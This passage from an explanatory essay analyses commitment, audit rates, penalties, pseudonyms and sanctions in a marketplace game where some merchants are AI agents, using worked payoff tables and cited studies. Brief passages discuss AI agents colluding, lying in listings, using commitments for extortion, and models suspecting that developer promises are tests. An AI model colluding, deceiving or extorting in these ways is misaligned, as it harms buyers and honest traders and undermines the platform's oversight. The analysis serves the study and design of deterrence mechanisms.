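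Merchants can use smart contracts too. In *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021), Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach show that one contract gives the ordinary Stackelberg equilibrium, while two give a *reverse Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the leader commits to a response to each action the follower might take, including each contract the follower might deploy.

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) starts with a game in which one player can hand over a coin or keep it, and the other can then trigger a nuclear war. Without contracts, the threat of war is not credible, so the first player keeps the coin. If the second player can deploy a contract that starts the war automatically unless the coin arrives, the first player hands it over. But if the first player can commit before the second, it can bind itself to keep the coin no matter what, so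 the threat has no effect.

The audit game shows how much the order of commitment can matter. Assume that a contract can bind a merchant to honesty, or to lying at a fixed rate. If the merchant commits first, it can deploy this contract: "If the platform commits to never auditing, I will lie in 19 percent of listings. Otherwise I will always lie." The platform accepts, because accepting gives it $-5 \times 0.19 = -0.95$, while refusing gives it at best −1, by auditing everything. The merchant then earns $2 \times 0.19 = 0.38$. If the platform commits first, it can promise never to audit a merchant who has committed to honesty, and to audit everyone else.

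| Who can commit | Merchant gets | Platform gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | −1 |
| Platform only | 0 | about −0.2 |
| Both, platform first | 0 | 0 |
| Both, merchant first | 0.38 | −0.95 |

The third row assumes that the merchant breaks a tie in the platform's favor. The platform's advantage comes from committing before the merchant does. If both can commit by contract, each will try to commit first.

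The power to commit can even hurt the party that has it. Landis and Schwartzbach examine two published escrow contracts for a buyer and a seller who don't trust each other. In one, the seller of a digital good publishes a short fingerprint of the file, both sides put down deposits, and a buyer who falsely disputes the delivery forfeits its deposit. With certain deposits, a seller who commits first can threaten to send a worthless file unless the buyer commits to disputing a good one. The buyer gives in because the file is worth more to it than the price and the lost deposit together. A buyer who couldn't make commitments would be safe from this threat. The seller gains nothing from the attack, but the model assumes that a seller with nothing at stake would rather see the buyer worse off. The other contract sends disputes to an outside judge and requires a deposit from anyone who contests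 one, and it resists the attack whichever side commits first.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that AI agents could serve as commitment devices because they can carry out complicated conditional promises. The same ability makes extortion and brinkmanship easier and mistaken promises impossible to reverse.

### What an outside auditor would have to check

A platform that doesn't want to put its rule into code could ask an independent firm to certify its audit rate. Whether that helps depends on what the firm sees. *Friend or Foe* (2025), a paper about delegating work to an AI that may be misaligned, summarizes a useful test from Lin and Liu. In Lin and Liu's model, a sender announces how its messages will depend on the facts. The announcement is credible if the sender does not want to switch to another scheme that produces the same overall mix of messages, because nobody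 could detect such a switch.

Suppose a platform announces that it audits 21 percent of listings in every category, but publishes only the overall audit rate. Half its listings are electronics and half are clothing, and clothing costs more to inspect. The platform could audit 42 percent of the electronics and none of the clothing without changing the overall rate. This would save money as long as clothing merchants believed the announcement, so the announcement fails the test. To detect the switch, an outside auditor would need to see how the platform draws its sample.

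### Does a little noise ruin the advantage?

So far the follower has seen the leader's choice perfectly, if it saw it at all. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens when it sees the choice with a small chance of error, and concluded that the first mover's advantage disappears. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example with these payoffs, the leader's first:

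| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, C is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so both play C and the leader gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader plays S, the follower responds with S, and the leader gets 5.

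Now suppose the follower sees a signal that is right 99 percent of the time. The leader can't always play S in equilibrium. If it did, the follower would know, so it would treat a signal of C as an error and play S anyway. But if the follower plays S whatever it sees, the leader does better by switching to C, which gives it 6. The only equilibrium without randomness is therefore the one where both play C. The same argument works for any amount of noise, however small.

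van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. In his example there is also an equilibrium in which the leader plays S with probability 0.99. A signal of C is then equally likely to come from a real C or from an error, and the follower, who can't tell which, responds with S about 49 percent of the time. That is just enough doubt to leave the leader indifferent between S and C. The leader's expected payoff is 4.99, almost the full 5. As the noise shrinks, this equilibrium approaches the Stackelberg outcome. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that, barring coincidences in the payoffs, games with more players also keep at least one of their no-noise outcomes when the noise is small.

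Theory alone doesn't settle which equilibrium people will reach. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had economics students play a similar game for five rounds, each time against a new opponent. There were 20 leaders in each treatment:

| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders playing S in round 1 | Leaders playing S in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 19 |
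| 10% | 7 | 14 |

At first, noise discouraged leaders from committing, as Bagwell's result would suggest. With experience, most of them went back to S, and most followers went along. Followers learned the leader's true choice after each round, which must have helped them learn how much to trust the signal. Still, the result suggests that Bagwell's conclusion describes one equilibrium more than it predicts how people will play.

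### Ten past cases

Bagwell's follower reasons from the equilibrium and discounts what it sees. A newcomer to a marketplace might instead judge the platform entirely by its record. Muthukumar and Sahai study this kind of follower, which sees only $N$ past actions by a leader committed to fixed probabilities. The follower treats the observed shares as the true probabilities and plays its best response to them.

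In the audit game, let the merchant look at 10 past listings. It lies if the platform audited fewer than two of them, since the share is then below 0.2. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of a lie is

$$L(p) = (1-p)^{10} + 10p(1-p)^9,$$

and the platform's payoff is $-p - 5(1-p)L(p)$, the cost of its audits plus the loss from lies that it misses. The same calculation works for a merchant who sees 100 cases and lies if the platform audited fewer than 20.

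| True audit rate | Lies after 10 cases | Platform's payoff | Lies after 100 cases | Platform's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 38% | −1.70 | 46% | −2.04 |
| 0.3 | 15% | −0.82 | 1% | −0.33 |
| 0.4 | 5% | −0.54 | under 0.1% | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1% | −0.53 | under 0.1% | −0.50 |

At a rate of 0.2, the textbook optimum, the platform does worse than the −1 it would get without commitment. More data doesn't help, because the merchant's estimate gets closer to 0.2 but still falls below it almost half the time, and any shortfall makes the merchant lie. With 10 cases, the best rate is about 0.45, which gives the platform −0.51.

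Muthukumar and Sahai prove that this is typical. Their result covers every game in which the leader has two actions, its best commitment is a mixed strategy, and its payoff drops suddenly on one side of that commitment. If the follower learns from samples, the leader falls short of the ideal payoff by an amount that doesn't shrink to zero as the sample grows. The ideal commitment usually makes the follower exactly indifferent, because the leader has moved it as far as possible without making the follower switch actions.

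Their remedy is to move the commitment slightly inside the region where the follower responds as the leader wants, with a smaller shift as the sample grows. The shortfall then shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The follower needs more observations than the leader's strategy has dimensions. A platform with a separate audit rate for each of fifty categories would therefore need a longer record than one with a single rate. In simulated games where a defender protects one of five targets from an attacker, the adjusted commitments did much better on average than the textbook ones, even with large samples.

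Zero-sum games are an exception because a follower's mistake can only help the leader. Muthukumar and Sahai show that in other games, the most a leader could gain by keeping followers confused also shrinks as the sample grows.

A merchant who reads the audit rate in a rule book and believes it doesn't need a sample. A credible announcement therefore saves the platform money: it can audit at 21 percent instead of 45. (A follower that knows the exact rate may still choose badly, which is a separate problem.)

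### When the announcement and the code differ

A language model acts on its *context*, the text available to it when it produces an answer. A rule can affect what the model writes only if it is in the context or the model learned it in training. The model's operator may know the rule but not have put it in the prompt.

The context may also contain the wrong rule. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (Lei and Lei, 2026) reports a mismatch between announced and actual rewards on AITRAP, a public platform where 22 language-model agents extend one another's chains of reasoning and earn credits for each step. On October 21, 2026, the platform announced that anyone who continued a chain at a depth of four steps or more would get ten times the usual reward. The code typically awarded 2.85 times the usual reward: 100 credits for the step itself, a bonus of 180, and 5 more that the platform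 recorded but hadn't yet paid.

Even that required four conditions. First, the step being continued had to be of a particular type, at least four deep, and by a different agent. Second, it had to have no continuation yet. Third, it had to be its author's first step of that type at that point in the chain. Fourth, the new step had to be the continuing agent's first attempt there. An agent that continued its own work missed the bonus and removed it for everyone who came later. A few steps met all four conditions and still earned no bonus, so there may be a fifth. The participants who worked this out had open access to the platform's data and needed five attempts over three days. The bonus had been running for at least 40 hours before the announcement.

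Lei and Lei leave nine explanations open, including a programming error, out-of-date documentation, a staged rollout and a deliberate choice. Their own formula makes out-of-date documentation look plausible. The bonus of 180 is nine times a base reward of 20, so the total would be exactly ten times the base if the base were still 20, but it was 100. The announcement may have used an old figure. Lei and Lei can't settle this, which is odd because the first author runs the platform, deployed the changes and published the announcement. He also created the four steps that the paper uses to illustrate the bonus.

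The study can't show whether the agents responded to the announced reward or the real one. Until the same update, the platform's software was built to favor the type of step that the bonus rewarded, so it partly determined the agents' choices. The study does show that on one live platform, an agent that had read the announcement would have been badly wrong about its payoffs.

A platform may be tempted to create such a gap on purpose. Suppose it announces that it will audit half of listings but audits only a tenth. If merchants believe the announcement, they are honest and the platform gets −0.1, which is better than it can get from any real commitment in the audit game. If they instead estimate the audit rate from 10 past cases, they lie 74 percent of the time and the platform gets −3.41. The bluff works only on followers who read the rule and never check it, as may be true of many language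 models.

### Promises to a model

A human merchant who doubts a platform's promise can ask other merchants, read the news, or go to court. A model usually has only its context, and whoever writes that context can make up both the promise and the evidence for it. The problem is worst when the promise comes from the model's developer, which also chooses the training data and can test the model on thousands of invented situations. A model that has learned how common such tests are has good reason to suspect that any particular promise is part of one.

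The usual remedies are much less effective here. A model that starts each conversation afresh can't build up a record of whether past promises were kept. It could look up a smart contract on a blockchain, but only through software whose output the developer might have altered. A digital signature would prove who made the promise, but only if the model already had a genuine key to check it against, and it would need a trustworthy source for that key.

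Public commitments made well before training seem more promising. If many independent sources describe a developer's promise and how it kept earlier ones, the model may learn about them during training. A developer could still fake this record, but it would have to tamper with a large body of text, which is harder than adding a line to a prompt. An outside body that holds the promised money or reports on whether the developer paid would also help, because the developer would have to deceive more people.

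A commitment can work even if the follower doubts it. Suppose a model thinks that an announced audit rate is real with probability $b$, and that otherwise there are no audits. If the announced rate is $r$, the model expects a rate of $br$, and honesty is its best response only if $br$ is at least 0.2. For an announced rate of 0.21, $b$ must be more than 95 percent, while for a rate of 0.5 it need only be 40 percent. A platform can therefore use a stricter rule to make up for some of its followers' doubt when they have no good way to check its promises.

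The operator is often easier to convince than the model, because the operator can read the contract, keep records of past audits and sue. It also pays the penalty when an audit exposes a lie, so it has a reason to put the true audit rate in the prompt. But the operator, like the platform, controls the model's context, and an operator that wanted its agent to lie could leave the rule out.

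## How can a penalty deter what the platform cannot observe directly?

In the audit game, an audit always detects a lie and never flags an honest merchant, but few real checks are that accurate. A platform that relies on buyers' complaints, like the one Yang and colleagues simulate, will miss lies that no buyer notices and penalize some honest merchants whose customers were hard to please.

### Probability times size

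The economic theory of deterrence largely follows Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. It assumes that a person commits an offense if the expected benefit is greater than what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. Write $g$ for the gain from a violation, $p$ for the probability of punishment and $F$ for the size of the penalty. Someone who cares only about average gains and losses has no reason to break the rule when

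$$pF \ge g.$$

In the audit game, $g$ is 2 and $F$ is 10 (the drop from 2 to −8), so the threshold is again 0.2.

Only the product of $p$ and $F$ matters here, so a platform could halve its audits and double the penalty without weakening deterrence. Becker concluded that if offenders don't mind risk, the cheapest policy makes punishment very rare and very harsh. Catching people uses resources, whereas a fine only moves money from one person to another. With a penalty of 1,000, the platform in the audit game could audit about one listing in 500.

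For people who care about risk, the probability and severity of a penalty aren't interchangeable. If the average penalty stays the same, a rare, harsh penalty is a stronger deterrent for risk-averse people, while a frequent, mild one is a stronger deterrent for people who like risk. Becker cites estimates for seven American felonies in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of punishment, which in his model means that the offenders liked risk.

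### When honest agents pay too

Now suppose the platform also punishes some agents that did nothing wrong. Let $d$ be the detection rate, the probability that it punishes a violator, and $a$ the false-alarm rate, the probability that it punishes an honest agent. A violator expects $g - dF$ and an honest agent expects $-aF$. Honesty is a best response when

$$F \ge \frac{g}{d - a}.$$

Suppose a lie earns an agent 10, the detection rate is 0.5 and the false-alarm rate is 0.05. Becker's simpler condition gives a penalty of 20, but a liar then breaks even on average while an honest agent loses 1 a round, so lying is still the better choice. The penalty has to be at least 22.2, which means an honest agent loses about 1.1 a round. If detection falls to 0.1, perhaps because merchants have learned which lies the checks miss, the penalty has to be at least 200. An honest agent then loses at least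 10 a round, the amount an undetected lie earns.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Smallest penalty that deters | Honest agent's loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 22.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 200 | 10 |

In the standard theory, convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012). The first two rows of the table illustrate this, since both have a gap of 0.5 between the two rates and need the same penalty. But honest agents are much better off in the first row, so a platform that cares about them should prefer removing false alarms to catching more liars.

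At the smallest penalty that deters, an honest agent's loss is

$$aF = \frac{g}{d/a - 1},$$

which depends on the *ratio* of the two rates. If the platform runs half as many checks, $d$ and $a$ both halve, the penalty has to double, and honest agents lose exactly as much as before. Rare, harsh penalties save the platform money without helping honest agents at all. To reduce their losses, the platform needs a signal that is better at telling them apart from violators.

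If the signal is poor, a penalty may drive honest agents away. Suppose that trading on the platform is worth 4 a round to any merchant, and that the rates are those in the last row. At a penalty of 200, every merchant expects to lose 6 a round, whether it lies or not, so nobody stays. A penalty of 100 is arguably worse, because an honest merchant expects to lose 1 a round while a liar expects to make $4 + 10 - 10 = 4$. Some operators would be honest even when lying pays better, and this penalty drives them out while the liars stay.

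### Asking for more evidence

A platform can sometimes get a better ratio from the checks it already has. Suppose it has two, each with a detection rate of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, and their errors are independent.

| The platform punishes when | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Smallest penalty | Honest agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| either check flags the agent | 0.75 | 0.0975 | 15.3 | 1.5 |
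| the first check flags it | 0.5 | 0.05 | 22.2 | 1.1 |
| both checks flag it | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 40.4 | 0.1 |

Requiring both flags lets half of the previously detected lies go unpunished, so the penalty needed to deter lying nearly doubles, but an honest agent's loss falls by more than nine-tenths. This improvement depends on the checks being independent. If both are language models with similar training, they will probably make many of the same mistakes, and the second check will help less than it does in the table.

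*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recommends a similar escalation when a platform suspects AI agents of colluding. A weak flag leads to closer scrutiny, more convincing audit findings lead to restrictions such as limited communication, and only strong evidence leads to a sanction. It also recommends making some audits random.

Idowu and colleagues also consider paying agents to report one another, but warn that an agent could file false reports against its competitors. Suppose false reports raise the false-alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.25 in the example with one check. The penalty then has to rise to 40, and honest agents lose 10 a round, even though the platform still catches half of all liars. The platform therefore has to verify reports before acting on them, which may take a lot of work if the evidence is an AI agent's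 own summary of what it saw.

### Every punishment a mistake

If a penalty deters everyone, the platform punishes only innocent merchants. With a thousand honest merchants and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, it penalizes about 50 of them each round.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) describes the same pattern in cartels. Firms that have agreed to restrict their output can't see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which drops if a member secretly produces more but also if demand is weak. The firms keep to the agreement while the price stays above a threshold. When it falls below, they compete for several periods and then return to cooperating. No firm cheats in this equilibrium, so only weak demand triggers these price wars. The firms still have to carry them out, because otherwise any firm could overproduce and blame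 the low price on weak demand.

A platform with an effective penalty has to do something similar, taking money from merchants who are almost certainly honest. That makes its commitment harder to keep. In the audit game, the platform's only reason to break its commitment was to save the cost of an audit. Here it also faces justified anger from the merchants it penalizes.

A harsher penalty doesn't solve this problem. In the audit game without commitment, it left the merchant lying as often as before. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026) reach the same result in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, using a richer model in which the environment switches at random between a high-risk state, when opportunities for violations arise, and a low-risk state, when none do. An inspector can't see the state and learns about it only by catching violators. Each violator gains $b$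 and pays a penalty $\gamma$ if caught, so monitoring deters only if its intensity is above $b/\gamma$.

With Che and colleagues' illustrative values, an inspector who ignores past data catches 30 percent of violations, and agents take 75 percent of their opportunities to offend. If the penalty doubles, the inspector catches only 15 percent, and agents still take 75 percent of their opportunities, for the same reason as in the audit game.

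An inspector who tracks past detections but monitors only when the immediate benefit covers the cost has the same average losses as one who ignores the data. This is because monitoring also produces the data, so an inspector who cuts back when conditions look safe learns little about whether they have changed.

A more far-sighted inspector does better because it monitors partly to find out whether the risk has returned, and so monitors more than the immediate harm would justify. Agents expect this and offend less, so the inspector's need for information partly takes the place of a commitment. With such an inspector, a harsher penalty does reduce violations.

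This advantage disappears if agents can see the same record of detections as the inspector. They then adjust how often they offend until extra monitoring is no longer worthwhile, and all three inspectors end up with the same losses. A platform that can't commit therefore has a reason to keep its detection history private. This is in tension with the case for letting outside auditors check how it draws its samples, though it could presumably show auditors its records without publishing them.

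### How much is there to lose?

A penalty can't take more than the agent, or the operator behind it, has to lose, and a low limit on penalties tends to force the platform to punish on weaker evidence. Suppose merchants put down a deposit of 20 and the platform has no other way to collect. With the two checks above, waiting for both flags requires a penalty of 40.4, and relying on one check alone requires 22.2, so the platform can't use either rule. It has to punish merchants whenever either check flags them, which is the rule that harms honest merchants most.

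The platform can increase the penalty by threatening to exclude a merchant, who would then lose future profits. Or it can reduce the gain from lying, for example by holding payments in escrow or limiting how much a new account may sell. Reducing the gain is especially useful with AI agents, which may post hundreds of listings before the first complaint arrives. If the only penalty is a single ban, $g$ in the formula has to include everything the agent can earn before the ban takes effect.

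Delay also weakens a penalty. *The Optimal Deterrence of Crime* (Wang and Pei, 2019), a study focused on impaired driving, uses a common model in which a person treats a loss delayed by $t$ as if it were divided by $1 + kt$, where $k$ measures the person's impatience. For an operator with $k = 0.1$ per week, a ten-week dispute process halves the force of a fine, so the platform would have to double the fine to compensate.

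Very large penalties can lower the detection rate. Becker suggests that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe. A platform's staff might similarly hesitate to take 200 from a merchant over one doubtful listing. If they let more cases go, $d$ falls and the required penalty rises again.

### Starting again under a new name

A bad reputation penalizes an agent only while it keeps its name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies reputation on the internet, where getting a new name may take only a few keystrokes. In the paper's model, members of a large population meet in random pairs each period. Each player in a pair gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the other gets 2. A fraction $\alpha$ of the players leaves each period, and newcomers replace them.

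If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous period, and nearly everyone then behaves well. But a player who can freely change names can cheat, take a new name and get the good treatment newcomers receive.

One solution is to make newcomers cooperate while established players take advantage of them, at least some of the time. A player who cheats and comes back as a newcomer has to go through this again, and so no longer gains by cheating. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues" and give examples from the early internet. A seller on eBay might make a new buyer wait until the check cleared, and a newcomer trading *Magic* cards had to send the first card.

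These dues also fall on true newcomers. The average payoff per period is about $1 - \alpha/(2-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of players who leave each period, compared with 1 when names are permanent. The average is about 0.95 if a tenth of players leave each period and 0.89 if a fifth do. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does substantially better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. If players never made mistakes, they could all threaten to stop cooperating forever after a single offense and never have to carry out the threat. But when mistakes happen, a single accidental offense would end cooperation across the whole market.

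A merchant that can return under a new name won't accept a penalty greater than the cost of starting again. In the example with a gain of 10, one check and a required penalty of 22.2, a new account must cost at least 22.2 in fees, deposits or lost early sales. An entry fee is the simplest option, but Friedman and Resnick point out that the same fee may keep poor players out without deterring rich ones. A refundable deposit is easier on honest merchants, but it requires a central authority to decide who forfeits it, a role that a marketplace platform already has.

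Another proposal is a pseudonym that each person can get only once. An intermediary checks the person's real identity and certifies a single name for each marketplace, using encryption so that it never learns which name belongs to whom. Other players can then distrust anyone without a certificate.

### What can a platform take from an AI agent?

Idowu and colleagues sort sanctions for AI agents into three groups: penalties to rewards or scores, limits on capabilities, and limits on participation. They focus on collusion, but a platform could use most of these sanctions against dishonest listings too. Money, as in human fines, is a fourth thing a platform can take away.

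| What the platform takes | Examples | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Money | keeping a deposit, withholding payment | the operator |
| Ranking | a lower trust score, fewer high-value deals | the operator, through lost sales |
| Tools | cutting off messages, shared memory or outside software | the operator, whose agent can do less |
| Access | probation, temporary suspension, permanent ban | the operator, unless it returns under a new name |

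The operator bears the loss in all four rows, so each penalty deters only if the operator changes the agent or its prompt in response. The exception is an agent that learns from its rewards. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Chica and colleagues examined pricing programs that learn by trial and error and tend to drift into collusion. The researchers added a penalty to the learning formula whenever a program's price exceeded the market average, and collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. A marketplace can rarely change the learning formula of agents that belong to other firms.

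The sanctions on tools and access can also work even on a follower that ignores incentives. Becker noted that prison reduces crime partly because prisoners can't commit offenses outside. Similarly, a suspended agent can't post a false listing, whether or not the threat of suspension affects its choices. A platform can also reject a suspicious listing and make the agent rewrite it under stricter instructions.

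Permanent bans are dangerous when the signal is noisy. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05 per round, a platform that bans agents at the first flag will remove 92 percent of its honest agents within 50 rounds. Idowu and colleagues reserve permanent bans for repeated or severe violations. They also warn of *chilling effects*, in which agents become so cautious that they avoid legitimate cooperation. For example, a merchant might leave a product's real but unusual feature out of the listing to avoid triggering a check.

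A platform also has to know whom to punish. Investigators of a human cartel can trace decisions to particular people, but Idowu and colleagues argue that it is extremely difficult to identify which part of a model or its training led to collusion, and that a sanction may unfairly punish a firm for behavior it never programmed. This matters less for false listings, because the platform can see which account posted the listing and hold the operator responsible whatever the cause.

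Collusion is harder to deter, since the platform may know only that prices in some market look wrong. Suppose an alarm goes off half the time if any of five sellers breaks the rules, and 5 percent of the time if none does. The platform can't tell who cheated, so it fines all five. If the other four are honest, a seller who cheats raises its own risk of a fine from 5 to 50 percent, and a fine of 22.2 is enough to deter cheating that gains it 10. But if another seller is already cheating, the alarm goes off half the time whatever this one does. Then $d$ equals $a$, and no fine is large enough. In a market with hundreds of agents, somebody is probably always cheating, so a collective fine would deter hardly anyone.

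Identity is even less stable for models than for people. Idowu and colleagues imagine a platform that sanctions "Model A", only for its developer to deploy "Model A.1", with one percent of its parameters changed and a clean record. There is no agreed standard for when a modified model counts as new. A platform can avoid the question by penalizing the operator and tying each account to something hard to replace, such as a verified person, a registered company or a large deposit. An operator that replaces a dishonest model will then keep the old model's bad record for a while, which at least gives it a reason to test models before deploying them.

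## What if the follower does not choose its best response?

The results so far assume that the merchant plays its best response. In some games this assumption is cautious, because a rule that stops a merchant that exploits every weakness also stops one that misses some of them. In the audit game, however, a rule that stops the first merchant may not stop the second, and a platform that assumes it will could end up worse off than if it had never committed.

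### Clever opponents and careless ones

The reasoning holds in zero-sum games. Suppose the platform's payoff were the negative of the merchant's, so that the platform lost 2 from an undetected lie and gained 8 from an audited one. If the platform audits a quarter of listings, a lie is worth −0.5 to the merchant and +0.5 to the platform on average, while an honest listing is worth 0 to both. The merchant's best response is to list honestly, which is the worst case for the platform, so a merchant who lies by mistake makes the platform better off. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, argue more generally that in a zero-sum game, ranking the follower's actions from best to worst for the follower also ranks them from worst to best for the leader.

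In the real audit game, an audit rate above 0.2 makes lying worse for the merchant than telling the truth. Lies can still harm the platform, so it depends on the merchant to act in the merchant's own interest.

| Audit rate | Merchant that plays its best response | Merchant that always lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −3 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |

(The first row assumes that the merchant breaks the tie in the platform's favor.)

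A leader's *guaranteed payoff*, or maximin value, is the most it can secure whatever the follower does. Here it is −1, which the platform gets by auditing everything. The platform also gets −1 without commitment, so if it assumes nothing about merchants, it gives up the whole benefit of committing.

The audit game is fairly typical in this respect. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call a leader's best commitment unstable if the follower has another best response to it that leaves the leader worse off. They prove that in a game with payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the leader's best commitment is, with probability 1, either a single action, which is stable, or a mixed strategy, which is unstable. (Zero-sum games are exceptions, but random draws almost never produce one.) They also show that the leader's possible loss at an unstable commitment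 is unlikely to be tiny. So when the textbook solution is to audit at random, the audit rate will usually be one at which the harmful action is just as good for the follower.

Von Stengel and Zamir show that a leader can usually get almost the same payoff by backing away from the tie, but this assumes the follower reliably notices a very small difference in its own payoff.

### A noisy merchant

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced *quantal response* to game theory in 1995 as a model of players who pick better actions more often, but not always. In the usual version, a follower facing the leader's strategy $x$ plays action $j$ with probability

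$$\frac{e^{k\,u_F(x,j)}}{\sum_i e^{k\,u_F(x,i)}}.$$

The number $k$ measures how strongly differences in payoff affect the follower's choice. At $k = 0$ the follower chooses entirely at random, and as $k$ grows its behavior approaches a best response. With two actions and $k = 1$, it picks the worse action about 27 percent of the time if the payoffs differ by 1, and about 5 percent of the time if they differ by 3. In *Responding to Promises*, Hebbar and Langbort (2024) describe the same behavior as maximizing expected payoff plus a weighted term that rewards randomness. If the weight is zero, the follower plays its best response.

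In the audit game, honesty is worth 0 and a lie is worth $2 - 10p$ at an audit rate of $p$, so the probability of a lie is

$$L(p) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(10p - 2)}}.$$

The platform's payoff is $-p - 5(1-p)L(p)$, as before.

| $k$ | Payoff at 0.2 | Payoff at 0.25 | Best audit rate | Payoff there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | −2.2 | −2.13 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −2.2 | −2.01 | 0.87 | −0.97 |
| 1 | −2.2 | −1.67 | 0.53 | −0.61 |
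| 10 | −2.2 | −0.28 | 0.26 | −0.27 |
| best response | −0.2 | −0.25 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

With $k = 1$, the textbook rate of 0.2 gives the platform −2.2, which is much worse than the −1 it would still get against this merchant without commitment. Without commitment, the platform would end up auditing about a third of listings. The merchant would then lie a fifth of the time, and the platform would get the same payoff whether or not it audited. Adding a margin of five percentage points to the textbook rate, which seemed generous when the merchant was rational, doesn't fix the problem. The best rate is about 0.53, which gives −0.61. Commitment therefore still helps against a noisy merchant, but the platform has to audit more than twice as often as the textbook rate.

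The payoff in the first column is −2.2 for every finite $k$ because the two actions are tied at a rate of exactly 0.2, so a quantal merchant lies half the time. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Beyond Best Response*. As $k$ grows, the leader's payoff from a textbook commitment approaches the *average* of its payoffs over the follower's tied best responses, whereas the strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes the follower chooses the one that is best for the leader. In the audit game, the average of −0.2 and −4.2 is −2.2, so the textbook calculation overstates the rule's value by 2.

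The standard reply is that the leader can nudge its rule to break the tie, but this works only if the nudge is large compared with $1/k$. At an audit rate of 0.21, honesty is better for the merchant by 0.1. The merchant still lies 47.5 percent of the time when $k = 1$, but less than once in 10,000 listings when $k = 100$.

Rahman and colleagues applied this to a game of decoys, in which a defender plants fake machines in a network and an attacker picks a target. Real networks contain many interchangeable machines, which create many ties. In one of their two games, the textbook commitment left the attacker indifferent among five targets, and the defender's predicted payoff was about half a point too high. In the other, which scored the same kind of vulnerabilities differently, nine targets tied and the prediction was about 17 points too high. Planning for a quantal attacker gave the defender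 between 46 and 175 percent more than the textbook plan, and the defender still did better when the attacker's precision differed from what the plan assumed. For moderately precise attackers, the two plans were nearly identical, and most of the gain came from small differences in how they treated ties. All the attackers were simulated, so the results are evidence about the mathematics but don't show how real attackers behave.

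A less precise follower is sometimes better for the leader. In the decoy game, a moderately confused attacker did the most damage, because an almost random one wastes many of its attacks. In the audit game, however, an almost random merchant lies half the time, and the platform does steadily better as $k$ rises, provided it adjusts its rule.

Noise has one advantage for a platform that learns by experiment. Hebbar and Langbort prove that against a quantal follower, the leader's payoff changes smoothly as its rule changes. With $k = 1$, cutting the audit rate from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the payoff from −0.62 to −0.76, and cutting it to 0.3 lowers the payoff to −1.24. A platform that trims its audits therefore gets some warning, whereas with a rational merchant its payoff would collapse suddenly once the rate fell below 0.2.

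### A merchant that ignores the rule

Now take a merchant that lies half the time whatever the audit rate. The platform's payoff is

$$-p - 5(1-p)\times 0.5 = -2.5 + 1.5p,$$

so it should audit everything and accept −1. The audits are worth paying for, since each one costs 1 and prevents an average loss of 2.5. But they only catch lies and don't deter any. The platform would audit everything even if it couldn't commit, which means that commitment is worth nothing here.

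A little calculus separates the two things an audit can do. For a merchant with any smooth response $L(p)$, raising the audit rate changes the platform's payoff by

$$\underbrace{5L(p) - 1}_{\text{catching}} \;+\; \underbrace{5(1-p)\,\bigl(-L'(p)\bigr)}_{\text{deterring}}.$$

The first part, the catching term, is the value of an extra audit when the merchant's behavior stays fixed. The second, the deterring term, is the value of the lies prevented by raising the audit rate. A platform that decides after the listing exists considers only the first part, for the same reason that Kydland and Prescott's policymaker ignored the effect of the expected policy. Commitment can therefore add value only through $L'(p)$, the merchant's *responsiveness*. For the noisy merchant with $k = 1$, at the best rate of about 0.53, the catching term is −0.82 and the deterring term is +0.82. The platform should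 keep paying for audits at this rate because they deter lies, even though nearly every audit finds an honest listing.

Responsiveness is different from rationality, and a follower can easily have one without the other:

| Merchant | Rational? | Responsive? | Platform's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the payoffs exactly | yes | yes | about −0.2 |
| Overestimates low audit rates | no | yes | about −0.1 |
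| Can't be made to pay a penalty | yes | no | −1 |
| Lies half the time out of habit | no | no | −1 |

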